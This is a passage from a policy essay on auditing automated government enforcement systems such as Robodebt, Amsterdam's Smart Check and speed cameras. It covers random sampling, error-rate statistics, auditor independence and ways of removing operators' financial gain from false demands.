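Early evidence on the new tribunal is limited. It received 3,754 social security cases between October 2024 and May 2025 and finished 3,889, including some it had inherited. The median case took 14 weeks, close to the 15 weeks for first reviews in the old tribunal's last full year. The Council's August 2025 paper describes the rules for sending social security cases to the panel but gives no example of a case being sent there. No public data showed whether the department was negotiating settlements at first review.

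The Council had resumed work by then. In May 2025, at the Attorney-General's request, it began an inquiry into social security appeals. It asked whether claimants should have one round of review or two, whether the department should attend first hearings, and whether the limits on access to the panel were appropriate. The inquiry is useful, but it examines the appeal system, not a particular agency's method of calculating debts.

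However, publishing an adverse ruling does not make an agency follow it. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the department was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. On 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the department announced that it would review the debts according to its own interpretation of the law. The ruling did not have the status of a panel decision, because it came from the old tribunal.

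### The cost of more appeals

More appeals can mean longer waits for everyone. Britain's benefits tribunal received 46,000 cases between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. It had about 129,000 open cases at the end of June, although a data problem may have inflated this by around 5,000. Cases closed that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average. When an operator has already collected the money or is withholding a benefit, a long wait lets it keep the money for longer and may discourage some people from appealing.

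The requirement to ask for reconsideration first keeps many cases out of the tribunal. IFS estimates that the tribunal would have received at least three times as many PIP appeals if everyone who asked for reconsideration had appealed directly instead. This is an upper bound, because the department changes some decisions at reconsideration. But its rejection rate rose from 66 to 74 per cent between 2019–20 and 2025–26, so cases increasingly stay out of the tribunal because people give up.

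Sending every automated finding to a tribunal would be far more expensive. At the $100 per case from the earlier example, 10,000 findings would cost $1 million to hear, and if the error rate were 30 per cent, most of the hearings would confirm correct findings. Hearing every case could still be worthwhile for large debts.

The IFS calculates that the benefits tribunal could have kept its backlog at the 2020–21 level over the next four years by adding about 13 per cent more capacity, or roughly 2,500 sitting days a year. It could also have done so by closing 0.6 more cases per sitting day. In 2024–25, the tribunal adjourned about one in five hearings without a decision, for example to wait for more evidence.

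## How can an audit find the errors that nobody appeals?

An auditor can find errors that nobody appealed by picking decisions at random and reinvestigating each one. American officials do this with unemployment claims, and their checks suggest that about 11 per cent of the 2023 refusals for insufficient past earnings were wrong. But an audit will miss an unlawful rule if the auditors apply the same rule. An operator that profits from its errors can also ignore the results unless someone else has the power to stop the system.

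### Five steps

Suppose an agency's software made 10,000 findings last year, each demanding $1,000. An audit could work like this:

1. The auditor draws 400 findings at random from the complete list, including debts that people paid without complaint and letters that came back undelivered.
2. The auditor hides the system's answer from the reviewers. If every file contained a finding, they could guess the answer, so the auditor mixes in some files that the system cleared. These also show how many real debts the system missed.
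3. Reviewers who do not work for the operator decide each case afresh, using records from employers and banks and the person's own account. Rereading the operator's file is not enough. Deanna Amato's file supported her debt until the department obtained her real earnings.
4. The auditor publishes the error rate and its margin of error.
5. The operator corrects the same mistake for everyone it affected, including people outside the sample.

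If 60 of the 400 findings are wrong, probably about 1,500 of all 10,000 are wrong, and refunding only the 60 would leave about 1,440 people with false debts. The reviewers should therefore record what caused each error. If one faulty calculation caused 45 of the 60, the operator can search all 10,000 files for it and should find about 1,125 cases. Errors with causes specific to one person are harder to trace and may require a review of every finding.

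### How many cases are enough?

The usual formula for the range around an error rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases sampled. With 60 errors in 400 cases, p is 15 per cent and the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent. If auditors drew many samples of this size, about 95 per cent of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate.

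The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of findings. A sample of 400 would give almost the same margin if the agency had made a million, so no scheme is too big to audit. But halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

The formula does not work when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The auditor can instead ask how high the true rate could be without an error turning up. If 1 per cent of findings were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. With a clean sample of only 30, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

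A random sample may also include too few people from a small group for the auditor to learn much about them. The auditor can solve this by sampling each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 people never answered the agency's letter and 2,000 did. The auditor reviews 200 cases from each group and finds 50 errors (25 per cent) among the people who never answered and 10 (5 per cent) among those who did. Since the first group makes up 80 per cent of the total, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5, or 21 per cent. Dividing the 60 errors by the 400 cases reviewed would give 15 per cent, which is too low.

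### When reviewers disagree or records are missing

Two reviewers should decide at least some cases separately. Suppose both reject the same 50 findings out of 400 but disagree about another 20. The error rate in the sample is between 12.5 and 17.5 per cent, depending on who is right, and reviewing more cases would not resolve the disagreement. A third reviewer can decide those 20, but the auditor should still publish the number of disagreements, because they may mean that the law is unclear.

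Reviewers' own mistakes matter most when the system rarely errs. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct findings, a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of 5 per cent.

Old cases may also lack evidence. If 60 of the 400 findings are wrong and reviewers cannot decide another 80, the error rate is between 15 per cent (if all 80 people owe the money) and 35 per cent (if none do). These 80 count as false positives because there is no evidence to support them, but the auditor should report them separately, since some of the people may owe the money.

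### Random audits of unemployment claims

Federal regulations require American states to audit random samples of unemployment claims. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, states examine about 24,000 paid claims a year. The ten states with the smallest workloads examine 360 each, and the others examine 480 each.

A separate sample covers refusals. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains that auditors examine about 150 refusals of each of three kinds in every state each year. The state may have decided that the person had earned too little to qualify, had left their job for a disqualifying reason, or had failed to meet a continuing requirement such as looking for work. The auditors conduct new interviews and collect new evidence. They report separately on errors that neither the state nor an appeal had already corrected, which appeal statistics cannot show.

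Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals were improper. In 2023 the rate was 11.26 per cent for refusals based on low earnings. The department estimates that states made about 1.43 million such refusals, so roughly 161,000 were improper. The auditors check only the kind of ground on which the state refused the claim, so some of these claimants may not have been entitled to benefits for another reason.

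California's results show why auditors need to define an error carefully. Auditors found mistakes in 97.45 per cent of the state's refusals for low earnings, but only 25.58 per cent of the refusals were improper. In most of the other cases, the state had not properly checked whether the person qualified on earnings from a different period, but the person would not have qualified anyway.

In Georgia, 34.81 per cent of these refusals were improper, mostly because the state had the wrong earnings on file. The samples contained only 134 cases in California and 146 in Georgia. By the formula above, each rate has a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points, so the difference between the states could be due to chance. O'Rourke also warns against ranking states, because their eligibility rules differ.

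The U.S. Department of Labor's main figures on improper payments leave out wrongful refusals. For 2025, its *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at 12.65 per cent of spending, or $4.55 billion, and underpayments at 0.50 per cent, or $179 million. These rates come from samples of paid claims, so they don't count someone who was refused all benefits as underpaid. A 1998 pilot study cited by O'Rourke estimated that wrongful refusals cost workers more than 3 per cent of all benefits paid. If that were still true, workers would have lost about $1.1 billion this way in 2025, six times the recorded underpayments.

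The U.S. Department of Labor wants to reduce the improper payment rate to 9.9 per cent in fiscal year 2026. States can help it meet this target by catching real overpayments, but also by refusing more of the doubtful claims.

### Food stamps and the 2025 law

The incentive to refuse is stronger in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps. States decide who qualifies, and quality-control reviewers check samples of their decisions. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62 per cent for fiscal year 2025. Grocery Dive reports that only ten states met the 6 per cent limit set by Congress, and that the department blamed the errors for more than $10 billion in waste. But the rate also includes underpayments, which are a loss to families, not the government.

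A 2025 law makes states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The requirement takes effect on 1 October 2027, and a state's share rises with its error rate, according to News From The States. Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data* adds that the 2025 results are the first that may count toward that share.

A different measure covers wrongful refusals. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of refusals in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. That figure can include correct refusals that came with a bad notice, so it does not show that half of the people refused were eligible.

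Suppose a caseworker is unsure whether a family qualifies for $300 a month. If she approves the claim and the family turns out to be ineligible, the $300 raises the state's payment error rate. If she refuses an eligible family, the rate does not rise, because the state paid nothing. The error rate discourages states from underpaying approved families, but it also gives them a financial reason to refuse applicants whose eligibility is uncertain.

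It is too early to know whether states are responding in this way. State-reported figures published by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS, 2026) put the national payment error rate at 9.58 per cent so far in fiscal year 2026. That could reflect more accurate decisions, more refusals or chance. APHSA, the association of state agencies, warns in *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) that the rate can fluctuate significantly. If wrongful refusals rise while payment errors fall, that would suggest that states are protecting their budgets at applicants' expense.

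### Other ways to test a system

Auditors can also test a system without reopening a random sample of findings, but each method has its own blind spots.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of findings | How many findings are wrong, and why | Mistakes that the reviewers make too |
| Planted test cases | Whether the operator handles a known case correctly | How often real cases go wrong |
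| Leaving a random group of flagged people alone | What happens to them if the operator does nothing | Whether an old debt is real, unless someone investigates it |
| Trial before launch | How the system performs in the trial | Problems that appear after launch |
| Access to code and data | What rule the system follows | Whether the data about a person are true |

The US tax authority, the IRS, has used planted cases for decades to check its telephone helpline. Ho and colleagues describe how government auditors first phoned the helpline with tax questions in 1978 and got the right answer about 87 per cent of the time. The IRS disputed some of the auditors' methods and set up its own test calls in 1988. It reported 90.4 per cent accuracy in 2023. The auditors acknowledged that nobody knew which questions would be representative, so a high score might not reflect accuracy on real taxpayers'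 calls.

Testers can also enter the same case twice and compare the results. The Dutch research organisation TNO found that a welfare-fraud program in the municipality of Nissewaard could give different results for identical information, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (2021). The municipality stopped using the program. This test would not have caught Robodebt's errors, because averaging the same income gives the same wrong answer each time.

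In Britain, about 59 per cent of the families whose child benefit HMRC suspended were eligible for it. Before suspending any payments, HMRC could have picked 400 flagged families at random and kept paying them while staff checked their cases. This would probably have shown that between 55 and 64 per cent were eligible. Some ineligible families would have been paid for longer, but the cost would have been small.

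### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested software called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. The city hoped it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

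Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that, in the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the people it had flagged, with no consequences for them. A wrong flag here meant an unnecessary investigation rather than a false debt. The table compares Dutch citizens with other applicants.

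| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model treated people without Dutch citizenship worse, but the fourth shows that its flags were wrong more often for Dutch citizens. An auditor who published only one of these measures could make the system look biased against either group. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, and adjusted the training data until most of the gap on that measure disappeared.

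In mid-2023 the city used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed.

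The city ended the pilot in November 2023 after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The testing had shown that the model did not work. If Amsterdam had relied on the first trial alone, it might have kept a system that was no better than its staff.

The city then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. It had found in its own tests that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than others, so an auditor should measure the old process as well as its replacement.

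### What journalists found in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the model's 315 inputs, which included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

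Rotterdam had also investigated a random sample of recipients and found that about 21 per cent had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake. According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If that means it found 50 per cent more rule-breakers, about 315 of every 1,000 people it selected had broken a rule and 685 had not. Random selection would have found about 210 rule-breakers in every 1,000 people.

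The journalists had access to the model, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the scores responded. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with good Dutch. A profile representing a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one representing a single Dutch man. Age affected the scores most, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

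But the journalists did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged some groups more often but not that it was wrong about them more often.

Few outsiders get even this much access. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam provided the model and code, and it released the training data by accident.

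Amsterdam could not legally share data about individual applicants, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, to its knowledge, this had not been done before. The arrangement protects privacy, but outsiders have to trust the operator's figures. The journalists saw no sign that Amsterdam had altered the results, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An operator with more money at stake might be less honest, so an independent body should run the tests.

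### When an accurate system breaks the law

An auditor who checked only whether Robodebt had divided people's income correctly could have reported almost perfect accuracy. Reading the system's rules would have been more useful than sampling, because a lawyer who saw the averaging rule could have questioned every debt that relied on it. The auditor should therefore get independent legal advice on the rules before the reviewers start. The reviewers should then apply the law rather than the operator's manual, or they may repeat the computer's errors, as Michigan's staff did.

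Legal advice would have helped less in the Dutch childcare cases, because the highest administrative court had upheld the demands. Auditors cannot overrule a court, but they can compare what the operator demanded with what it had overpaid. If auditors had regularly reported gaps like that in the earlier example, where parents owed €10,800 because of a €450 mistake, parliament might have questioned the rule sooner.

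### Is evaluation part of due process?

Ho and colleagues argue that the US Constitution already requires agencies to test automated benefits systems. An agency that has never measured its errors can't apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, because it doesn't know how much another safeguard would reduce them.

Ho and colleagues also think appeals and lawsuits do little to make a whole system accurate. The federal case over Michigan's fraud software focused largely on the notices people received rather than on how the agency had designed and supervised the software. They find further support for evaluating whole systems in laws against arbitrary government decisions and in rules on testing what agencies buy. But they acknowledge that courts are reluctant to order evaluations under the laws against arbitrary decisions, and that the main due-process cases have not required agencies to evaluate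 whole systems.

Their argument is persuasive as a reading of *Mathews*, since the test makes little sense if nobody measures the errors. A random audit would also give a court much better evidence than the appeal statistics that the Supreme Court distrusted in that case.

A testing requirement could also discourage agencies from replacing bad manual systems. Missouri's food stamp agency, for example, had so few staff that applicants could not get the interviews they needed, and a federal court ordered monitoring of its performance. Ho and colleagues therefore want the amount of testing to depend on the risk, with more testing after launch and lighter rules for pilots that affect few people. The limit on how many people are affected matters because an operator could call almost anything a pilot. Medicare's WISeR pilot covers six states.

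The testers must also compare the system's decisions with the correct ones. When Wisconsin tested a tool for clearing delayed unemployment claims, it compared the tool's predictions with earlier staff decisions. The error rates ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 per cent, but they measured only how often the tool disagreed with staff, who may have been wrong themselves. The state then rejected a recommendation to keep testing the tool.

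### Who chooses the auditor and who can stop the system?

An operator that profits from errors has little reason to order an audit. In the example of 10,000 findings, reviewing 400 cases at $500 each would cost $200,000 and reveal about $1.5 million in false debts, which the operator would have to cancel or refund.

Even when an operator orders an audit, it can influence the result by choosing and paying the auditor, who may want more work. Amsterdam consulted Deloitte, which approved Smart Check. A council that included benefit recipients opposed it, but the city went ahead with the pilot. This does not show that Deloitte was biased, since it gave its approval before there were live results. But a legislature or public audit office could choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee, so that a favourable result would not help the auditor win the next contract.

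Public bodies can have a stake too. The agency that runs Medicare audits the WISeR companies, but Medicare keeps most of the savings when those companies refuse treatment. American states investigate their own samples of unemployment claims, although federal rules set the method.

City and national audit offices in the Netherlands are more independent of the systems they examine. In 2021, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that the city did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, and that welfare recipients could not tell what part the fraud model had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations and suspended the model that year. In *Algoritmes getoetst*, the national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine government algorithms against criteria it had already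 published. Publishing the criteria first makes it harder to lower the standard when the results are bad.

Someone must also have the power to act on the results. Australia's welfare department launched Robodebt nationwide despite the results of its own test and pilot. In Amsterdam, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the city's pilot because he thought it would be very difficult to justify.

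A rule written before launch would depend less on one official's judgment. For example, a regulator could order the operator to stop the system if the lower end of the estimated range for its error rate was above 5 per cent, and let it resume only when the upper end of a new range was below 5 per cent. With 60 errors in 400 cases, the lower end is 11.5 per cent, so the system would have to stop. It could start again if a later sample of 400 cases contained only 10 errors.

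Stopping the system would also delay the collection of real debts, since 85 per cent of the findings in this example are correct. The regulator could reduce that delay by letting the operator keep asking people for payslips while barring it from issuing demands or taking money.

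## Can the operator's gain be removed?

Lawmakers have removed some of the gain, but operators and contractors have usually kept part of it. Ohio cuts state aid to towns that collect traffic-camera fines, yet one village still took in $4.3 million in a year. Maryland bans paying camera companies per ticket, but in some towns the companies' pay still seems to rise with revenue. Damages would have to be many times the sum in dispute to deter errors that are rarely discovered, and immunity rules often prevent people from collecting damages at all.

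### What happens to the $910

In the earlier example, the operator makes an average of $910 from each false demand for $1,000, because only one wrongly accused person in ten appeals. Suppose the operator also hires a contractor for 20 per cent of what it collects. The table shows how the gain from one false demand is divided under different rules, excluding any flat fee.

| Rule | Contractor's gain | Operator's gain |
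|---|---|---|
| Contractor keeps its commission even if the person wins an appeal | $200 | $710 |
| Contractor returns its commission if the person wins (clawback) | $184 | $726 |
| Flat fee | $0 | $910 |
| Flat fee, and people who win get a refund plus twice the debt | $0 | $750 |
| Flat fee, and all the money goes to a separate fund | $0 | −$10 |

The clawback makes little difference because only 8 in 100 false demands end in a successful appeal. A flat fee shifts the contractor's stake in errors to the operator. The separate fund works best because the operator pays for appeals and receives nothing, although the government as a whole still keeps $920.

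A fifth remedy, suspending the system when its error rate is too high, also threatens the operator's income from correct findings.

### Sending the money elsewhere

Police in New Mexico kept all the proceeds of forfeiture until 2015, when the state abolished civil forfeiture and sent the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to its general fund. According to the Institute for Justice's *New Research*, the state also stopped police from handing property worth less than $50,000 to federal agencies, which could have shared the proceeds with the police.

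The institute's finding that crime did not change comes from *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?* (McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter, 2026). The study cannot isolate the effect of redirecting the money, because New Mexico changed several rules at once. It also did not measure wrongful seizures.

Utah's experience suggests that police seize less when they cannot keep the proceeds. Voters there chose in 2000 to send forfeiture money to schools. NCPA's *Civil Asset Forfeiture in the States* reports that the share of agencies seizing assets fell from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. NCPA, a think tank, supported such reforms and did not compare Utah with other states. Utah's legislature let police receive forfeiture money again in 2004.

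A city can also ignore the reform. The Daily Signal reported that Albuquerque was still targeting vehicles months after New Mexico's law took effect, under a programme that a federal court later ruled against in *Harjo*. Police had a fairer complaint about costs. A chief quoted in Police Magazine's *New State Forfeiture Law Cuts into New Mexico Agencies' Budgets* (2015) objected that agencies would have to store seized goods without compensation.

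Ohio lets towns keep their camera fines but cuts their state aid by the same amount. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the cuts in 2022. WOSU's *Unanimous Ohio Supreme Court rules state can withhold money from cities* (2022) reports that many cities had abandoned cameras because of state restrictions.

But the state cannot withhold more aid than a town is due. WKYC reported that Newburgh Heights was raising about $2 million a year from its cameras and officer-taken photos, while its mayor put its state aid at $100,000. Losing all of that aid would have cost the village only about 5% of what it raised in fines.

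The state also pays back fines from school zones, and towns must spend that money on school safety under the Ohio Revised Code's *Reports on fines resulting from traffic law photo-monitoring devices* (2026). Dayton kept its cameras despite losing $600,000 in aid. Only a quarter of its fines came from outside school zones, according to Dayton Daily News' *Dayton keeping traffic camera program despite $600K and growing state penalties*. Carscoops' *One State Just Can't Stop Its Traffic Cameras Printing Money* counts 15 Ohio communities still using cameras, including Newburgh Heights, which collected $4.3 million in one year from two cameras.

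Maryland lets local governments spend camera money only on public safety, and any camera money above 10 per cent of their total revenue goes to the state. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note Senate Bill 652* (2014) records that five municipalities handed over $2.2 million in fiscal year 2011, but none handed over anything in the next two years.

"Public safety" is broad enough to include ordinary police costs. Seat Pleasant spent camera money on officers' regular salaries, and Smithsburg used some to pay the mortgage on its police station, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025). If a town would have paid these bills anyway, the camera money frees the same amount for other uses. Stricter limits can work better. The Vindicator (2026) reports that one Ohio city had spent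 less than 10 per cent of its camera money, after its lawyers blocked purchases such as three SUVs for the school district.

Redirecting revenue does not remove the incentive created by savings targets. Robodebt's repayments already went to the national government, and officials still had to deliver the savings they had promised. Money saved by refusing benefits cannot go to a separate fund because nobody collects it. A government could instead count savings toward a target only after an independent audit had subtracted those that came from errors.

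### Paying camera companies a flat fee

Maryland has long banned per-ticket fees for contractors that operate speed cameras. Several local governments paid them anyway, arguing that they operated the cameras themselves. In Baltimore County, the contractor Xerox received about $19 from every $40 ticket until a judge ruled the contract illegal, according to *Baltimore judge* (2013) on the legal blog Overlawyered. Drivers could not enforce the ban because Maryland's highest court had found that the law gave them no right to sue, according to an editorial in The Washington Times (2012).

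In 2014 the legislature extended the ban to any contractor that processes citations. Local governments warned that flat fees usually cost more, and Baltimore County said its costs might double. But in fiscal year 2025 the county paid its contractor about 21 per cent of its camera revenue, compared with nearly half of each fine under the old contract. Cheaper technology may explain some of the fall.

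The ban may not have fully separated contractors' pay from camera revenue. In the commission's 2025 report, ten small towns with two cameras each paid contractors between $12,139 (Church Hill) and $104,797 (Colmar Manor), but all ten paid between 35 and 41 per cent of their camera revenue. A flat monthly fee per camera would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The report does not give the contract terms, so it does not prove that anyone broke the law. The law bans fees that depend "on a per-ticket basis" on the number of citations, and may allow other formulas.

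Phoenix openly pays its speed camera contractor according to how many tickets are paid. The Daily Dot's *Phoenix Outsourced Its Speed Camera Program to a Private Company* (2026) reports that the contractor, Verra Mobility, gets $20 for each paid ticket and serves tickets at people's homes when they do not answer the mail. The fee gives the company a reason to pursue people even when the camera was wrong.

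A flat fee has the opposite weakness, because the contractor earns the same for careful and careless work and can save money by checking less. On the first day of Baltimore's relaunched camera programme in 2017, a new contractor submitted the same file twice and sent duplicate tickets to 962 people, according to Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017). The city cancelled the duplicates. Maryland's deadline for ending per-ticket contracts had passed two months earlier, so a per-ticket fee probably did not cause the error.

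### Charging contractors for errors

Baltimore's earlier cameras had much worse problems. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun found that at least seven of the 83 cameras were prone to fining drivers who were not speeding, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). The city put the error rate at 0.25 per cent. A consultant's audit then found that 10 per cent of tickets were wrong and another 26 per cent were questionable, according to Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams*.

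The city kept the audit secret until the Sun obtained it. The mayor's office called the audit inconclusive in its *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) and said the city had already shut down the cameras and refunded drivers.

Maryland now makes contractors pay if more than 5 per cent of the violations they submit in a year are erroneous. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on speed cameras, they owe at least half the fine for each error and must cover any refunds.

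This gives a city a financial incentive to look for errors only if it expects to find many. Suppose drivers have paid 1,000 tickets of $40 each. If the city finds 40 errors, it refunds $1,600 and gets nothing from the contractor. If it finds 60, the contractor covers the $2,400 in refunds and pays the city another $1,200. The city therefore gains from looking only if it expects to find more than 50.

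Baltimore did not keep the records it needed to claim this money. The Baltimore City Department of Audits' December 2018 *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* found no error reports for most of the period it examined. The transportation department first told the auditors that it kept no such records, but later responded with an error rate of 2.9 per cent. Nearly all the errors it counted were violations that reviewers had rejected, so the figure is not comparable with the 10 per cent of tickets in the earlier audit.

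For fiscal year 2025, Baltimore reported no erroneous citations out of 577,069. Frederick, a much smaller city, reported 1,097 out of 18,632, or 5.9 per cent. If Frederick's errors met the legal definition of an error, the contractor would owe at least $21,940 plus refunds, compared with the $898,498 it received that year. The definition covers only technical faults under the contractor's control, and a ticket's dismissal in court does not by itself count as one. Baltimore's figure is therefore more likely to result from how the city counts errors than from cameras that made none.

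### Suspending the system

Maryland law allows local governments to cancel a contract over errors but does not require it. Baltimore shut down its cameras after newspaper reports, not because an error limit required it. An automatic rule would take that choice away from the operator.

Suppose an operator issues 10,000 demands of $1,000 a year, and 30 per cent are wrong. If it spends $50 checking each demand and drops the false ones, it makes $6.5 million. If it checks nothing, it makes about $9.7 million. A regulator would have to suspend the system for about four months each year to remove the advantage of not checking. This would work only if the operator permanently lost those four months' demands. If it could send them after the suspension, it would lose little more than interest.

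The easiest way to avoid such a rule is to have no error rate to report. In Maryland, the contractors usually hold the data. The Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability's *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes one local government that could not supply its records because of a dispute with its contractor. Mount Rainier's former contractor refused to provide data for individual cameras.

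If a town in Ohio fails to report its camera fines, the state stops the town's aid until the report arrives. A suspension rule could likewise treat a missing audit as a failed one.

### Paying people more than they lost

In the earlier example, where only 8 per cent of errors led to a refund, errors became unprofitable only with a penalty of $11,375 on top of each refund. If the operator pays ten years later, the penalty has to be about $18,500 at a 5 per cent discount rate. But if an audit finds half of all errors and the operator must pay each person automatically, a refund plus $1,000 is enough. With audits, much smaller damages can therefore deter errors.

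Actual schemes usually pay much less. Bexar County in Texas began refunding drivers in 2026 after the state's attorney general deemed its speed-camera system unlawful (Medel, 2026, *Bexar County to pay back tickets issued through unlawful speed-camera system*). Refunding everyone removes most of the gain, but the county had the use of the money until it paid the refunds.

US tax law goes further by letting taxpayers recover their economic losses from unlawful collection, up to $100,000 if the tax authority was negligent and $1 million if it acted recklessly or intentionally. They must first complain to the authority and then sue within two years. The law compensates people who bring a claim but does not multiply their payment to account for those who never do.

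An operator may also avoid paying by dropping a case before it loses. Federal forfeiture law makes the government pay lawyers' fees and interest to an owner who "substantially prevails". In 2013 the tax authority seized $32,820.56 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa. The government later dropped the case, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to award her fees because the government was still free to sue again. A better rule would treat an operator as having lost if it returns the money after a lawsuit begins.

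### Who can be made to pay?

In the United States, people often cannot recover money from a state even if it broke the law. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could order Illinois to follow federal benefit rules in the future but could not make it pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld. A state can then keep the money it withheld unless its own law allows claims, as Michigan's now does in some cases.

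Cities have less protection, since the Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that they cannot avoid damages for constitutional violations by showing good faith.

The rules for contractors are less settled. In 1997 the Court denied guards at a privately run prison the immunity that officials have, but in 2012 it granted that immunity to a private lawyer working for a city. A company selling fraud-detection software to many agencies looks more like the prison company, because competition and insurance already give it reasons to manage its risks. But a company that only followed an agency's instructions could argue that the agency should pay.

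Other claims fail on procedural grounds. In one Maryland camera case, a trial court held that drivers had given up their right to challenge the system by paying their fines, according to the questions on appeal published by Maryland Courts. One of the men suing Michigan over its fraud findings lost because he had missed a six-month deadline. LaGrone (2026) reports in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* that Florida drivers challenging school-zone and school-bus cameras have met dismissals and delays while fines accumulate.

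Officials who are sued personally rarely pay with their own money. They are immune from damages in federal civil-rights cases unless the law already clearly forbade what they did, and their employers usually pay when they lose. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in police misconduct cases.

Making officials pay for every false debt would also be a mistake. An official on a fixed salary gains nothing from a correct debt but could lose their savings over a false one, so they would have reason to approve very few or to hide their errors. A government could instead dismiss or fine only officials who knowingly conceal adverse legal advice or audit results. This would not punish honest mistakes, but judging by Robodebt, proving concealment can take years.

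### The case for keeping the incentive

An agency that gains nothing from stopping fraud might do too little to stop it, and the losses can be large. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid. Gilman describes gangs using stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states at once.

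Weak enforcement can also hurt people who are entitled to benefits. After a large fraud scandal in Minnesota, the Trump administration froze child care and welfare funding for Democratic-led states, including some with no connection to the crimes.

Removing the gain may also lead to more injuries, if a city drops accurate speed cameras because it can no longer keep the fines. A review of 28 studies, cited by Maryland's legislative analysts, found that speed cameras reduced crashes by 8 to 49 per cent.

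These are good reasons to fund enforcement, but not to pay agencies for false accusations. Averaging a laid-off worker's wages would not have caught a gang using stolen names. Legislatures can pay for identity checks and investigators from the general budget, without letting agencies keep the penalties.

If a legislature still wants to reward results, it can base the reward on a random audit. Suppose an agency earns $100 for each correct finding and loses $100 for each false one, with the error rate estimated from the audit. With 10,000 findings, it would earn $700,000 if 85 per cent were correct and $900,000 if 95 per cent were. The agency could then expect to gain from accusing one more person only if that person was more likely than not to owe the money.
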